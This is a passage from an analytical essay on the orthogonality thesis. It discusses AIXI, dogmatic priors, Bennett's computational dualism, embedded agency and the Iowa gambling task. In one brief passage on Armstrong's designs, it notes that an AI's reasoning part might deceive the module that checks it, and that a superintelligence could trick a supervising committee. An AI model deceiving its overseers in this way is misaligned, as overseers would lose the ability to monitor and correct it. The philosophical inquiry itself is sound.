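where the sum runs over all the programs that still fit. It repeats the calculation after every answer.

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Hutter describe a game in which someone tosses two coins and the player earns a dollar for correctly guessing whether there will be zero, one or two heads. AIXI would start by considering many programs that might describe the game, including some in which the coins are biased. If the coins seemed fair, it would settle on guessing one head, which is right half the time, while zero and two are each right a quarter of the time. If nearly every toss came up heads, it would switch to guessing two.

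Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can carry out this calculation. Hutter also describes a cut-down version, AIXI-tl, that considers only programs of up to l bits and runs each for at most t steps. Its computing time is of the order of t × 2^l, and 2^l is about 10^30 even if l is only 100.

Legg and Hutter turned the same idea into a measure of intelligence. Write K(μ) for the length of the shortest program that describes an environment μ, which is its Kolmogorov complexity. The intelligence of an agent π is then

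Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

with the sum running over all computable environments. The chess computer Deep Blue would get a very low score, since it does superbly in one fairly complex environment and badly almost everywhere else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off would beat it. AIXI gets the highest possible score, which is no surprise, because the examiner weighs environments exactly as AIXI does.

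### Where the goal enters

In AIXI's rule, the goal appears only in V, the sum of rewards. AIXI weights each program by its length and discards those that don't fit the history. Neither step depends on what the rewards are for. If the coin game rewarded wrong guesses, AIXI would believe the same things about the coins but would guess zero or two, since each is wrong three-quarters of the time.

One can even reverse the goal. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns an agent that minimises reward into one that maximises it. Getting the lowest possible score on the Legg-Hutter measure is therefore just as hard as getting the highest. Reversing the evaluation in Stockfish did not produce a good losing engine, because Stockfish relies on learned judgments and shortcuts that suit winning. AIXI uses no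 shortcuts and looks ahead to the end of its life under every program that fits its observations.

In one sense, however, AIXI's final goal never changes, because it always seeks more reward. *Universal Intelligence* compares the agent to an animal in training, whose only goal is to get more treats, though the trainer can get it to do any number of tricks. AIXI in a world that rewards it for making paperclips is therefore more like Yudkowsky's paid workers than like an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake. A designer could replace the reward with another function of what the agent observes, but would still face Arbital's problem of how to specify a goal about diamonds in the outside world.

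The Legg-Hutter measure is also a poor fit for the intelligence axis on Bostrom's graph. It adds up an agent's rewards across all environments, including some that reward making paperclips and some that reward destroying them, so it measures the ability to adopt whatever goal the environment rewards. An agent that ignored these rewards and only counted sand would score badly, however clever it was. To credit its skill, an examiner would have to rewrite the rewards around the agent's goal.

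### From an impossible agent to a possible one

AIXI works with any reward signal, but it is uncomputable, so it is weak evidence about agents that could exist. In *General purpose intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong tries to address this by imagining an AIXI-like super-agent that has to design an AI to achieve the super-agent's goal. The AI must be able to exist in our universe, even though the super-agent could not. The super-agent would pick the most effective design that meets this condition.

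Armstrong concludes that anyone who denies the thesis must believe that there is some goal G with all of these properties:

- No efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world.
- A designer with unlimited intelligence and resources would fail to produce one.
- A human society would also fail, even with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive.
- No course of training or evolution could lead to one.
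- A rich and highly motivated human society could not achieve G itself, since a society can count as an algorithm too.

The super-agent adds less to this argument than it seems to, because it would find only the most intelligent paperclip-maximiser possible, which might still be unintelligent. Armstrong acknowledges that most of the claims on his list follow from the first claim and merely illustrate its strength.

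The example of a human society is better evidence, because we know people can organise themselves to do almost anything if the motive is strong enough. But it has the same gap as the argument about workers paid to make paperclips, because its people would still have ordinary human values. Armstrong can call G the society's goal because, under his loose test, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points.

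Armstrong next asks which goals people could give to an AI of roughly human ability, assuming they could build one. Human goals already range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and instrumental goals vary even more. Someone threatened with a gun will do almost anything, without becoming less intelligent. He therefore suggests combining two parts in one program, a simple one that checks progress toward G and punishes failure, and a clever one whose overriding goal is survival.

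This design could work even if critics are right that intelligence requires certain values, because the clever part could have whatever values it needed while the whole system had G as its goal. But this concedes a lot to the critics, since the part that does the thinking would not want G for its own sake. The clever part might also find a way to deceive the part that checks on it. Armstrong makes a similar point about using a committee of human-level AIs to supervise a superintelligence, and he accepts that this would fail if the superintelligence could trick any such committee.

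He considers the thesis most vulnerable for superhuman AI, because the process of building one might not be able to reach every goal. Under what he calls "convergence", every superintelligence people could build would end up with one of a few goals. Under "incompleteness", large categories of goals would be out of reach. He thinks convergence is very unlikely because builders who wanted some other goal G would do everything they could to stop their AI from drifting away from it, and all of them would have to fail. He admits that this argument is weaker against incompleteness, which would be enough to refute the thesis.

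Armstrong's best argument here concerns an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of different actions. Anyone could connect an Oracle to a human-level AI with goal G. The human-level AI would ask the Oracle what each option would lead to, then choose the one that best served G. The combination would be a superintelligent agent with goal G. Armstrong says that anyone who denies the thesis must hold that nobody could build an Oracle.

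If the Oracle answers everyone's questions honestly, the argument is convincing against the idea that intelligence brings morality with it, but weaker against the idea that it brings *some* values. If predicting the world superbly required caring about truth, the Oracle would care about truth. The combined system could still turn everything into paperclips, but it would contain a final value that nobody had chosen.

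When Armstrong introduced the *General purpose intelligence* paper on an online forum, he said it would succeed if it forced his opponents to offer positive arguments, instead of just assuming that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality. Michael Timothy Bennett, a computer scientist, has since offered a positive argument against the thesis, based on a problem with AIXI rather than on morality.

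### What a change of machine costs a predictor

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A task that takes one line in one language can take fifty in another. AIXI's weights therefore depend on which universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, is used to define them, and there are infinitely many to choose from.

For many purposes the choice hardly matters. Any universal machine can imitate any other if it first reads a translator, a program that tells it how. If the translator is c bits long, then for every object x,

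K_new(x) ≤ K_old(x) + c,

and c is the same whether x is a short string of digits or a simulation of the weather.

The same is true of mistakes in prediction. Hutter gives a bound for an ideal predictor that weights programs by length. If a sequence follows a fixed rule that takes K bits to describe, the predictor will make at most about 1.4 × K mistakes in total. Switching to a new machine with a 100-bit translator raises this limit by about 139 mistakes, which may matter early on but is negligible over an unlimited future.

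In 2003 Hutter said that AIXI "(slightly)" depends on the choice of machine, and he expected AIXI to be universally optimal. He already knew that acting was harder than predicting, and gave an example in which the agent's first action sends it either to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, or to "hell", where every later reward is 0. In a second world the two actions have the opposite effects. No agent can do well in both worlds unless it already knows which one it is in.

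A predictor sees the outcome even when its guess is wrong, as when someone forecasts sunshine and then sees rain. But an agent learns only about the actions it takes, so a false belief about an untried action can last forever.

### Two levers

Suppose an agent with a long life can pull lever A or lever B on every turn. Lever A gives a reward of 0.1 each time and lever B gives 1, but the agent doesn't know what B gives. It would do best to try B and then keep pulling it.

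Now suppose the agent weighs hypotheses using an odd universal machine. If a program begins with a 1, the machine stops reading and simulates a "trap" world, in which A always gives a reward of 0.1 but pulling B once ends all rewards forever. If a program begins with five 0s, the machine ignores them and runs the rest as an ordinary machine would. The odd machine is still universal, since it can run any program an ordinary machine can if five 0s are added to the start.

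The trap world's program is one bit long, so its weight is 1/2. Every other program starts with five 0s, so their weights add up to at most 1/32. The agent therefore starts with a probability of at least 16/17, or about 94%, that it is in the trap world.

Over a long life, pulling A forever has an expected value of at least 0.94 × 0.1, or 0.094, per turn. Pulling B is worth nothing in the trap world and at most 1 per turn in any other, so its expected value is at most 1/17, or about 0.059. The agent therefore pulls A, which has the higher expected value.

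It then receives 0.1, exactly as it would in the trap world. The other programs can at best predict this equally well, so their share of the total weight never grows. After a million turns the agent is at least as sure about the trap as when it started, and it is still receiving a tenth of the reward it could. Its reasoning is correct, because trying B is a bad bet given its starting weights.

For a predictor, the same five bits would add at most about seven mistakes.

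The agent would be more willing to try B if A gave a smaller reward, such as 0.01, because it would then have little to lose. The threat of losing all later rewards also would not deter an agent that cared only about the next one.

### Scores that depend on the machine

Leike and Hutter prove a general version of this result. For any computable policy, there is a universal machine that makes AIXI follow that policy as long as its expected reward for doing so stays above some tiny amount. They call the resulting weights a *dogmatic prior* (a prior is what an agent believes before it has any evidence). For example, if the policy predicts only every third digit of a binary sequence correctly, an AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior would be right a third of the time, while coin tosses would be right half the time.

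Another of their machines makes AIXI indifferent among its actions. The machine uses the first part of each program as a list of instructions for flipping the agent's actions before they reach the world. Every pattern of flips has equal weight, so all actions look equally good for as many steps as the list covers. If AIXI lives no longer than that, every policy is optimal by AIXI's own standard.

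These results also affect the measure of intelligence. If the examiner's machine stays fixed and AIXI uses a suitably bad one, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. If the examiner uses the bad machine instead, a normal AIXI can score close to 0 while other agents score close to 1. With the right machine, even a policy of doing nothing scores very close to the highest possible. Hibbard (2014) had likewise shown, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, that one can build a reference machine for the measure around any environment.

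Even with a sensible machine, an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that, according to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019). This gives the choice of machine more influence on the score, because the machine determines which environments count as simple.

The obvious solution is to require a natural machine. Hibbard repeats a suggestion by Legg and Hutter to use the one with the fewest internal states. Others have suggested a machine that needs only a short translator to and from some standard one, but someone would have to choose the standard, and the rule would still allow machines with simple prejudices, like the five-bit one about lever B. Leike and Hutter report that one researcher tried to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another and found that the calculation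 has no stable answer. They conclude that AIXI, which Hutter had earlier called parameter-free, is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

The results show what can happen to AIXI with an unlucky or malicious choice of machine, not what usually happens. In worlds where no mistake is permanent, an agent of this type that looks far enough ahead eventually does as well as possible, whatever its starting weights. AIXI also always learns to predict correctly how well its own policy will do, though it may never learn whether another policy would have done better.

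The main remedy is to make the agent explore more than its goal seems to justify. BayesExp, a modified agent, does this, and over time its average performance approaches the best possible from wherever it finds itself, whatever machine it uses. This bears on whether a paperclip-maximiser would need to be curious. Arbital's answer was that a capable agent would investigate whatever was worth investigating for the sake of paperclips. The agent with two levers follows that approach and never investigates B. It would have done better by trying things out of curiosity than by calculating whether they were worth trying.

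But an exploring agent could have any reward function, so this gives no reason to think that some goals are incompatible with intelligence. Exploring also requires BayesExp to take actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to lose it a great deal of reward. It could even meet its standard by falling into an inescapable trap, because no agent could do better from there.

### Bennett's case against software minds

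Bennett (2024), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, thinks AIXI's problem results from a larger mistake, which he calls "computational dualism". Descartes held that an immaterial mind works the body through the pineal gland. Bennett says AI researchers similarly imagine an intelligent program that acts on the world through hardware.

He represents the usual picture as three nested functions,

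f₃(f₂(f₁)),

where f₁ is the software, f₂ is whatever interprets it, and f₃ is the world in which it pursues its goals. How well things go depends on the whole expression. One can't say how good f₁ is by itself, because a different f₂ would turn the same software into different behavior. AIXI is the best choice of f₁ only if f₂ is the right machine. Bennett thinks the same is true of all software, which is only ever a state of some piece of hardware.

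He therefore drops the distinction between software and hardware, and describes an agent by what its body can do. He defines an *abstraction layer* by a vocabulary, a finite set of facts that can be true or false of the world. A statement is any set of those facts that can be true together. A task consists of some inputs and the outputs that count as correct, and a policy is a statement that restricts the system's outputs.

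Suppose a robot's vocabulary has three facts, which can be true in any combination: the left wheel is turning, the right wheel is turning, and the lamp is on. This allows eight statements, counting the empty one. Four include "the left wheel is turning", and two include both that and "the lamp is on". Bennett measures the *weakness* of a policy by the number of statements that include it, so the policy that mentions only the left wheel is weaker. If both policies fit the examples so far, he recommends the weaker one because it doesn't commit the robot to anything about the lamp. In general, he says explanations should be no more specific than they need to be.

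Bennett equates intelligence with learning to generalise from as few examples as possible. He argues that within a given layer, no rule does this better than choosing the weakest policy that fits. That gives an upper bound on intelligence for that layer, which can be raised by also choosing the vocabulary that allows the weakest correct policies for the task. His doctoral thesis, *How to Build Conscious Machines* (2025), reports experiments on binary addition and multiplication in which a preference for weak policies generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of a preference for simple ones.

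The proof assumes that all tasks in a layer are equally likely. Bennett defends this by arguing that any other assumption would mean the environment favored some goals over others. But real agents surely don't face a random sample of all possible tasks, so a policy that is best on average over all of them may not be best for the tasks they do face.

He infers from his results that artificial general intelligence will be "safer, but more limited" than theorists have supposed. It will be more limited in the sense that any physical system has a finite vocabulary and so can't reach the ideal. But we can't infer from this bound how far above human ability a physical system could get, and a system well below the bound could still be dangerous.

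The bound also applies equally to all goals. Bennett's recipe for the best possible learner is the same for every task, so his theory seems to provide an excellent agent for each one. Some tasks leave little room for intelligence, such as his example of finding meaning in random noise. But these are limits on the tasks themselves, much like those the word "tractable" already covers.

### Whether a biased body refutes the thesis

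In *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis*, a 2025 preprint, Bennett applies this argument to goals. He treats AIXI's universal machine as a kind of body that determines everything AIXI does. He argues that every body is biased toward some goals over others, that any policy is optimal in some body, and that any body is optimal for some goal. He concludes that intelligence and goals are not independent, because intelligence depends on the body and the body favors certain goals. Bennett first called his target the "strong" orthogonality thesis, but he removed "strong" in the second version.

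The agent with two levers shows that he is partly right. Suppose it has the opposite goal, wanting as little reward as possible, but runs on the same odd machine. It thinks that B will probably end all rewards, which is what it wants, so it pulls B on the first turn and receives a reward of 1. This is impossible in the trap world, so it discards the program for that world and can soon learn that A is the lever to pull. The agent that wants high rewards never discovers that it is not in the trap world, even though it starts with the same evidence, machine and rule for choosing. Replacing only the goal in the formula therefore changed how well the agent did.

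This does not refute the weak form of the orthogonality thesis, which needs only one suitable combination of mind and body for each tractable goal. The weak form could be true even if, as Bennett claims, every body suits some goals better than others. A defender can reply that we may choose a suitable machine for each goal. If the odd machine is bad for an agent that wants high rewards, the agent can run on one without the trap program. Bennett supports part of this reply when he says that any policy can be optimal in the right body.

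The reply would be too easy if it allowed any change of machine. An examiner can make an agent that does nothing score highly by choosing a strange machine for the measure, but the agent would still do nothing. A defender of the weak form has to hold the world and the standard of success fixed and change only the agent. That is possible in the example, where removing the trap program would lead the agent to more actual reward.

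The two goals may not even need different machines. An ordinary machine with no bias about the levers would suit both agents. Bennett argues that no body is completely neutral, but a slight bias would do little harm. He would need to show that the bias is large for the bodies and goals that matter.

AIXI's universal machine is also probably not much like a body. In Leike and Hutter's proofs, it determines how much weight each hypothesis gets. These weights are starting beliefs, and the same laptop could run programs with very different starting beliefs. A real body matters in other ways, through what it can sense and do and how much energy it has. These could favor some goals over others, but theorems about AIXI's prior can't show by how much. Bennett himself introduces his three functions as an informal analogy, with "significant abuse of notation".

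His argument does succeed against the idea that a piece of software has a fixed amount of intelligence, whatever its body or goal. This is a problem for Bostrom's graph, which treats intelligence and goals as independent axes. If a program's intelligence depends on its machine and on what it is trying to do, one can't change its goal and assume that it stays equally intelligent. This doesn't refute the weak form of the orthogonality thesis, because the highly intelligent agents with different goals can run on completely different machines.

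The practical form of the thesis is easier to challenge. A company that has already built a system can't choose a new machine for every goal, just as Stockfish's programmers couldn't make it good at losing by changing one number. If the system's starting assumptions suit its old goal, it may do badly at the new one without any sign that something is wrong.

### An agent outside its own world

AIXI is also limited as evidence for either side because it is defined as if its policy were fixed and nothing in its world could overwrite it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but can't be changed by anything in the game. A real AI would run on a computer inside the world, where people could switch it off, damage it or edit its goal.

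AIXI can't correct this by learning about itself. It considers only worlds that a computer could simulate, at least approximately, and its own calculation is harder than anything in those worlds, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains AIXI.

Wyeth and Hutter examine an obvious repair, which they call joint AIXI. It looks for programs that explain its actions and observations as a single sequence, instead of treating its actions as coming from outside. They test it on a world that only repeats the agent's last action back to it. A person would notice the pattern almost immediately, but Wyeth and Hutter prove that there are sequences of actions for which joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next observation will be a copy.

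This is a worst case, because the actions have to follow a pattern that no computer could generate, and joint AIXI might never choose them. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it would behave well if it chose its own actions. They also find that, with a small change, joint AIXI learns any world that responds to its actions in a fixed way, even when an adversary picks the actions. The change is to rescale the probabilities so that they always add up to 1.

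Other researchers have gone further. *Reflective AIXI* considers a wider range of worlds, including ones that contain agents like itself, and Wyeth and Hutter think it solves the problems they found with joint AIXI. *Self-AIXI* is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, and learns about both. In the most extreme proposal, the agent is only a collection of bits inside the program that runs its world. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this model assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence.

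Placing an agent inside its world does not by itself tie its intelligence to a particular goal. Joint AIXI forms beliefs differently from the original AIXI, but it still chooses whatever leads to the highest total reward, and a designer could replace that reward as easily as in the original.

Neither the original nor these repairs describes an agent with limited computing power. Reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, which Wyeth and Hutter call its main and serious limitation. Such an agent can manage without habits, hunches or any sense of what is important, because it can run every program and compare every plan. A physical agent has to ignore nearly all programs and plans without examining them, and it may need values of its own to decide which ones to examine.

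## The objection that values are part of how a mind reasons

An agent that can't examine every plan needs some way of choosing which plans to examine. People seem to do much of this by feeling. Someone who gets a bad feeling about a footbridge may turn back without considering how it might collapse. If every capable mind depends on something like this, some values are part of its reasoning, and that reasoning may not be compatible with every final goal.

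### Mitchell's integrated system

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) describes four fallacies that she thinks make AI researchers overconfident. The fourth, "Intelligence is all in the brain", is the idea that the mind processes information and the body matters only for taking it in and producing behavior. Mitchell prefers the theory of embodied cognition, which holds that thought depends on perception, action and emotion. She cites evidence that the brain structures involved in thinking are extensively connected to those that control the senses and movement, and that everyday language describes abstract things in physical terms, as when someone "grasps" an idea.

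She also thinks that emotions and the biases that come with social life help make intelligence possible, though AI researchers tend to treat them as separate from intelligence or as obstacles to it. In her view, human intelligence seems to be "a strongly integrated system" in which common sense, a sense of self, desires and emotions depend on one another, and she doubts that these can be separated.

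Mitchell criticises Bostrom's paperclip-maximiser and an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Russell imagines a superintelligent climate control system that is given the job of returning carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to do it by reducing the human population to zero. Mitchell objects to the idea that such a machine could be superintelligent yet lack basic common sense. She says that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea that "pure rationality" can exist apart from emotions and culture.

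This claim is cautious and concerns human intelligence. Mitchell says it is unclear whether the attributes can be separated, and she later lists this as an open question. To refute the weak form of the orthogonality thesis, she would have to show that they are inseparable in every possible mind. The lack of support from psychology is not much evidence of this, because psychologists study people and other animals, and would have found no purely rational minds even if engineers could build one.

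"Common sense" can also mean knowing what people would find absurd or horrifying, or caring about it. Russell's machine would need to know this to predict that people would resist being killed, but his example only requires that it not care. Neurologists have studied patients who seem to show a similar separation between knowing and caring.

### Four decks of cards

*Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) describes E.V.R., a typical patient with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. He often made decisions that were bad for him and did not learn from the results. Yet he got perfect scores on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people have to work out a hidden rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. When researchers described social problems and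 ethical dilemmas to him, his answers were as good as other people's.

Ordinary tests could not detect what was wrong with him, so the researchers invented a card game, now known as the Iowa gambling task. The player borrows $2,000 in play money and chooses cards one at a time from four decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty.

| Deck | Payment per card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
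|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, adding up to $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, adding up to $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

Players know that they should make as much profit as possible and that they can switch decks whenever they like. They don't know the pattern of penalties or that the game ends after 100 cards. It is very hard to calculate which decks are best, so players have to rely on a general impression. When the researchers asked some players with superior memory and IQ to think aloud and keep track of the penalties, even they could not give a net figure for each deck.

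The researchers compared E.V.R. and six similar patients with 44 people who had no brain damage and nine with damage to other parts of the brain. The healthy players tried all the decks, favored A and B for a while, and gradually moved to C and D. E.V.R. and the six similar patients started the same way but kept going back to A and B. The nine people with other damage played like the healthy group. E.V.R. took the test four times in all, with six months between the third and fourth, and did not improve, though healthy players did.

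The patients may have found large rewards irresistible, or they may not have minded penalties. The researchers tested both explanations with a version in which the penalty came first and the reward later. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia*, a 2025 review, reports that healthy players again learned to prefer the good decks and the patients did not. Bechara and his colleagues concluded that the patients were insensitive to future consequences, good or bad.

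Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. He thinks that as people gain experience, their bodies learn to react to the options they are considering, and that these reactions mark each option as promising or dangerous. *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996) tested for such reactions by measuring skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, in seven patients and 12 healthy people. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task*, another 2025 review, reports that such patients reacted after wins and losses but never developed the reaction that healthy players have just before choosing from a bad deck.

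Mitchell's view seems to predict exactly this. The patients could still reason, but without the right feelings they could not use their reasoning to run their lives.

### Doubts about the card game

In a 1997 study, Damasio's group stopped the game at intervals to ask players what they knew about it. On average, healthy players had a hunch about the decks by around the fiftieth card and could explain them by around the eightieth. But they seemed to start making good choices before they had even a hunch, as if bodily signals were guiding them.

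Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the original questions had been too vague. They asked 20 students those questions, such as "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game", and gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire that asked them to rate each deck and estimate what it would pay. The students answered after 20 cards and then after every ten. Each time, most of the second group could identify a deck that had done well for them so far. They identified the good decks more reliably than they chose them. Maia and McClelland don't rule out unconscious signals, but they think the results can be explained without them.

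They also point out that the skin reactions may have been a response to risk. In the original game, the bad decks have the biggest swings between winning and losing. When other researchers gave the good decks the biggest swings instead, players reacted more strongly before choosing from those decks.

A third problem is the order of the cards. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* lists the payments. A player who takes only from deck B wins $100 on each of the first eight cards and is $800 ahead when the ninth costs $1,250. Eight cards from deck D would have earned only $400. Preferring deck B at first is therefore sensible, and the patients' real difficulty may be with reversal learning, the ability to give up a choice that used to pay.

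In *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage* (2005), Fellows and Farah found that trouble with reversal learning seemed to explain most of the difference between patients with ventromedial damage and healthy players. Maia and McClelland report that when Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, these patients did about as well as healthy people. Patients with dorsolateral damage also did poorly in the original game, but reversal learning did not seem to be the reason. A low score therefore does not by itself show that a player's emotions are impaired.

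Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) reply in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that their hypothesis depends on whether an emotional signal is present, and never depended on players being unaware of which decks were good. Several of their patients had worked out which decks were bad and chose them anyway. They also think that abandoning an old choice requires an emotional signal to stop, so a problem with reversal learning would not count against their hypothesis. Many of these patients do very well on the Wisconsin test, where they also have to give up a rule that has been working.

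The two sides disagree about what connects knowing to doing, and the card game alone probably can't settle the question. Both accept that some of these patients can say which decks are bad and still keep choosing them, so knowing the facts was not enough for good decisions, whether the missing connection was an emotion or something else. Bechara and his colleagues also accept that emotions can make decisions worse, and that these patients do better than healthy people in certain tasks.

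### What the patients had lost

By Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skilful planning, E.V.R. had lost some of his intelligence, even though he could still reason well about problems others described to him. Mitchell makes a good case that human planning includes some kind of evaluation, and that people plan badly when that evaluation fails.

But nothing in the study suggests the patients had lost the final goal of doing well. After a large penalty they avoided the deck for a while, as healthy players did, and then returned to it too soon. They seemed to lack a lasting dislike of decks A and B.

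That dislike was only a means to an end. The healthy players learned to prefer deck C within a single session, not for its own sake but because it served a goal the experimenters had just given them. If the goal had been to lose as much money as possible, they would presumably have learned to prefer decks A and B. The card game suggests that people need to become attached to effective means, whatever end they are pursuing.

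A critic could reply that people learn these preferences through a system of fear, pain and pleasure that evolved to serve human needs. This may well be true, and some goals might be beyond us as a result, because we could never feel the right way about them. But that would be a limit on human beings, since an engineer could use a different system for learning preferences.

E.V.R.'s damage also occurred in adulthood, so his case can't show whether someone could develop normal intelligence without these reactions. Anderson, Bechara and colleagues (1999), in *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage*, studied two adults whose prefrontal damage occurred before they were 16 months old. Both had severe problems with social behavior but normal basic cognitive abilities. This is some evidence that ordinary cognitive abilities can develop without a normal response to future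 consequences. But the study had only two patients, and damage to one region doesn't remove all of a person's emotions and desires.

### From staying alive to noticing what matters

Francis Heylighen (2026), who studies complex systems at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, makes an argument in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that would apply to machines as well as people. He starts by contrasting a river, which does nothing about drying up, with a thirsty animal, which will travel a long way to find water. Living things have to keep rebuilding themselves out of food and other resources, and they die if the process stops. Some things help an organism to keep going and others threaten it, and Heylighen thinks values come from this difference.

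A species could evolve to avoid poisonous berries because the animals that eat them die. An animal does much better if it dislikes the taste and spits the berry out. The psychologist Donald T. Campbell called mechanisms like this *vicarious selectors*, because they stand in for natural selection and reject a bad action before it can kill the animal. Even a bacterium has one, since it changes direction when it senses that food is getting scarcer. More complex organisms have selectors that reject bad actions earlier. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn bush, and an animal that recognises the bush can avoid the pain altogether.

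Heylighen stresses that no part of the animal adds all this up into a single score. Hunger, fear and curiosity each respond to different things, and which one controls the animal's behavior can change in a moment, for instance when a twig cracks nearby.

These selectors also affect what an animal notices. Vision picks out dangers and opportunities and mostly ignores the background. A foul taste is both an evaluation of the food and a prediction that it may make the animal ill. Heylighen therefore calls values "relevance filters", and says that in living things prediction and evaluation can't be separated.

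He then argues that an agent without such filters would have to consider every possible course of action and trace all their consequences, and there are far too many. He calls this the frame problem, the difficulty of finding what is relevant without examining everything.

If an AI's only goal were to make paperclips and it decided to eliminate every obstacle, it would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, tree roots, nesting birds, sunspots and endless other threats. The solutions would also interfere with one another. Replacing wood with metal would keep out termites but make rust more likely, and replacing metal with concrete would introduce concrete rot. Heylighen concludes that an AI which judged everything by one goal would be overwhelmed. He thinks language models avoid this because they absorb human values along with human knowledge, a claim researchers can test by experiment.

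### Thirty to the power of sixty

To show how fast the possibilities multiply, Heylighen uses chess. A player has about 30 possible moves per turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so the number of possible sequences is roughly

30^60 ≈ 4 × 10^88.

This is more than the number of particles in the universe. Language has even more possibilities, since a 500-word answer using a vocabulary of 10,000 words could be any of 10^2000 sequences, nearly all of them nonsense.

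A computer that is a million times faster can look only about four turns further ahead, because each extra turn multiplies the work by 30, and 30^4 is 810,000. Alpha-beta, the search procedure in Stockfish, can at best reduce the number of sequences to about its square root, which for a whole game is still about 2 × 10^44, too many to search.

With 30 possible moves per turn, looking ten turns ahead means considering about 590 trillion sequences. A filter that reliably narrowed each choice to the best two moves would reduce that to 1,024.

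Heylighen's figure shows that nobody can choose a chess move by examining every possible game. Any physical agent has to ignore almost everything it could consider.

The figure doesn't show which values the filter must use. Chess is an awkward example for Heylighen, because chess programs with a single objective already play far better than people. Stockfish's network identifies promising positions without hunger, fear or a sense of fairness, and all its learned preferences are guides to winning.

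Heylighen accepts that rules of thumb can keep a search manageable, but objects that they usually work only for a particular kind of problem. The one general method he recognises is *hill-climbing*, repeatedly taking whatever step seems to lead upward and backing up after a dead end. The agent must be able to judge whether each step is in the right direction, so he says it needs a system of values. But the agent could judge each step just by estimating how much it helps with its one goal. A paperclip-maximiser, for example, could estimate which step was likely to lead to more paperclips.

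The number of possibilities also can't be what makes the real world too hard for such an agent. Heylighen counts theorem proving and coding among the tasks where extra computing power greatly improves results, even though the number of possible proofs and programs is unlimited. He says these problems are well structured, while societies, markets and the weather are uncertain and full of surprises. That difference is real, but uncertainty about the weather would hinder an AI that wanted to help people just as much.

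### Learning what to ignore

People also learned much of what they know about games from other people, which raises the question of whether a machine needs human judgment to get started. Mitchell cites *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, a 2017 paper by researchers at Google DeepMind. It describes a program that learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. Its only standard for which moves were worth considering was whether they led to a win.

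The same seems to be true of other objectives. Changing the goal changes which filter a system needs, but training can provide the new one. For example, Stockfish's programmers could train a new network for the version designed to lose.

Mitchell warns against describing such programs in human terms. She says DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, has no human-like goals or idea of winning. That is a good reason not to call it ambitious, but it can still learn what to ignore. A more serious limitation of games as evidence is that their rules specify every legal move. As Müller and Cannon pointed out, a chess program never has to consider anything outside the board. Games show that a system can learn what to ignore for an arbitrary objective in a closed world, but they are weaker evidence about an open one.

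People manage in the open world without considering everything. The owner of a paperclip factory does not list every possible obstacle. She deals with rust when she sees it, insures against fire, and accepts a plan that seems good enough. When she plans a business trip, she thinks about flights and hotels, not individual footsteps. Heylighen is right that nobody could eliminate every obstacle, but nobody needs to. An agent that cannot find the perfect plan could still find far better plans than people do.

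The factory owner has human values, though, and perhaps those values help her see what matters. Yudkowsky's example of people who make paperclips for pay has the same gap. To fill this gap, defenders of the orthogonality thesis need to explain how an agent could have the useful parts of human judgment without the final goals that go with them in people.

Part of the answer is that an agent can value many things as means to its goals. Arbital makes this point about curiosity, and caution could work the same way. An agent that wanted paperclips would have reason to protect its sensors, keep spare parts and avoid mistakes it couldn't undo.

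An agent could have a general habit of looking into unfamiliar things because doing so had usually been useful. It then wouldn't need to calculate whether each investigation was worthwhile, which would add to its calculations and so might seem to bring back the frame problem. Designers could combine this habit with any goal, and it might even help in cases like that of the agent with two levers, where calculation went wrong.

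A fixed habit of exploring can look like valuing exploration for its own sake. The difference is in what the agent would do if it learned that the habit no longer served its goal. A good chess player tries hard not to lose her queen but will sacrifice it if that leads to checkmate, whereas someone who valued queens for their own sake would hesitate. Agents with limited time can't keep checking all their habits, so they will sometimes keep ones that have stopped being useful. That would affect an agent with kind goals as well as one that wanted paperclips.

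### When a means becomes an end

In Heylighen's own account of evolution, natural selection favors whatever helps organisms survive and reproduce, and this single standard produced filters such as taste, pain, fear and curiosity. He describes these as proxies for fitness. The process took billions of years and no agent was in charge of it, but it shows that a rich set of filters need not come from a rich set of standards.

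Yet the resulting animals do not have fitness as their goal. People enjoy sweet food for its own sake, even when they know it is bad for them. The liking for sweetness began as a proxy for good nutrition and has become a final goal.

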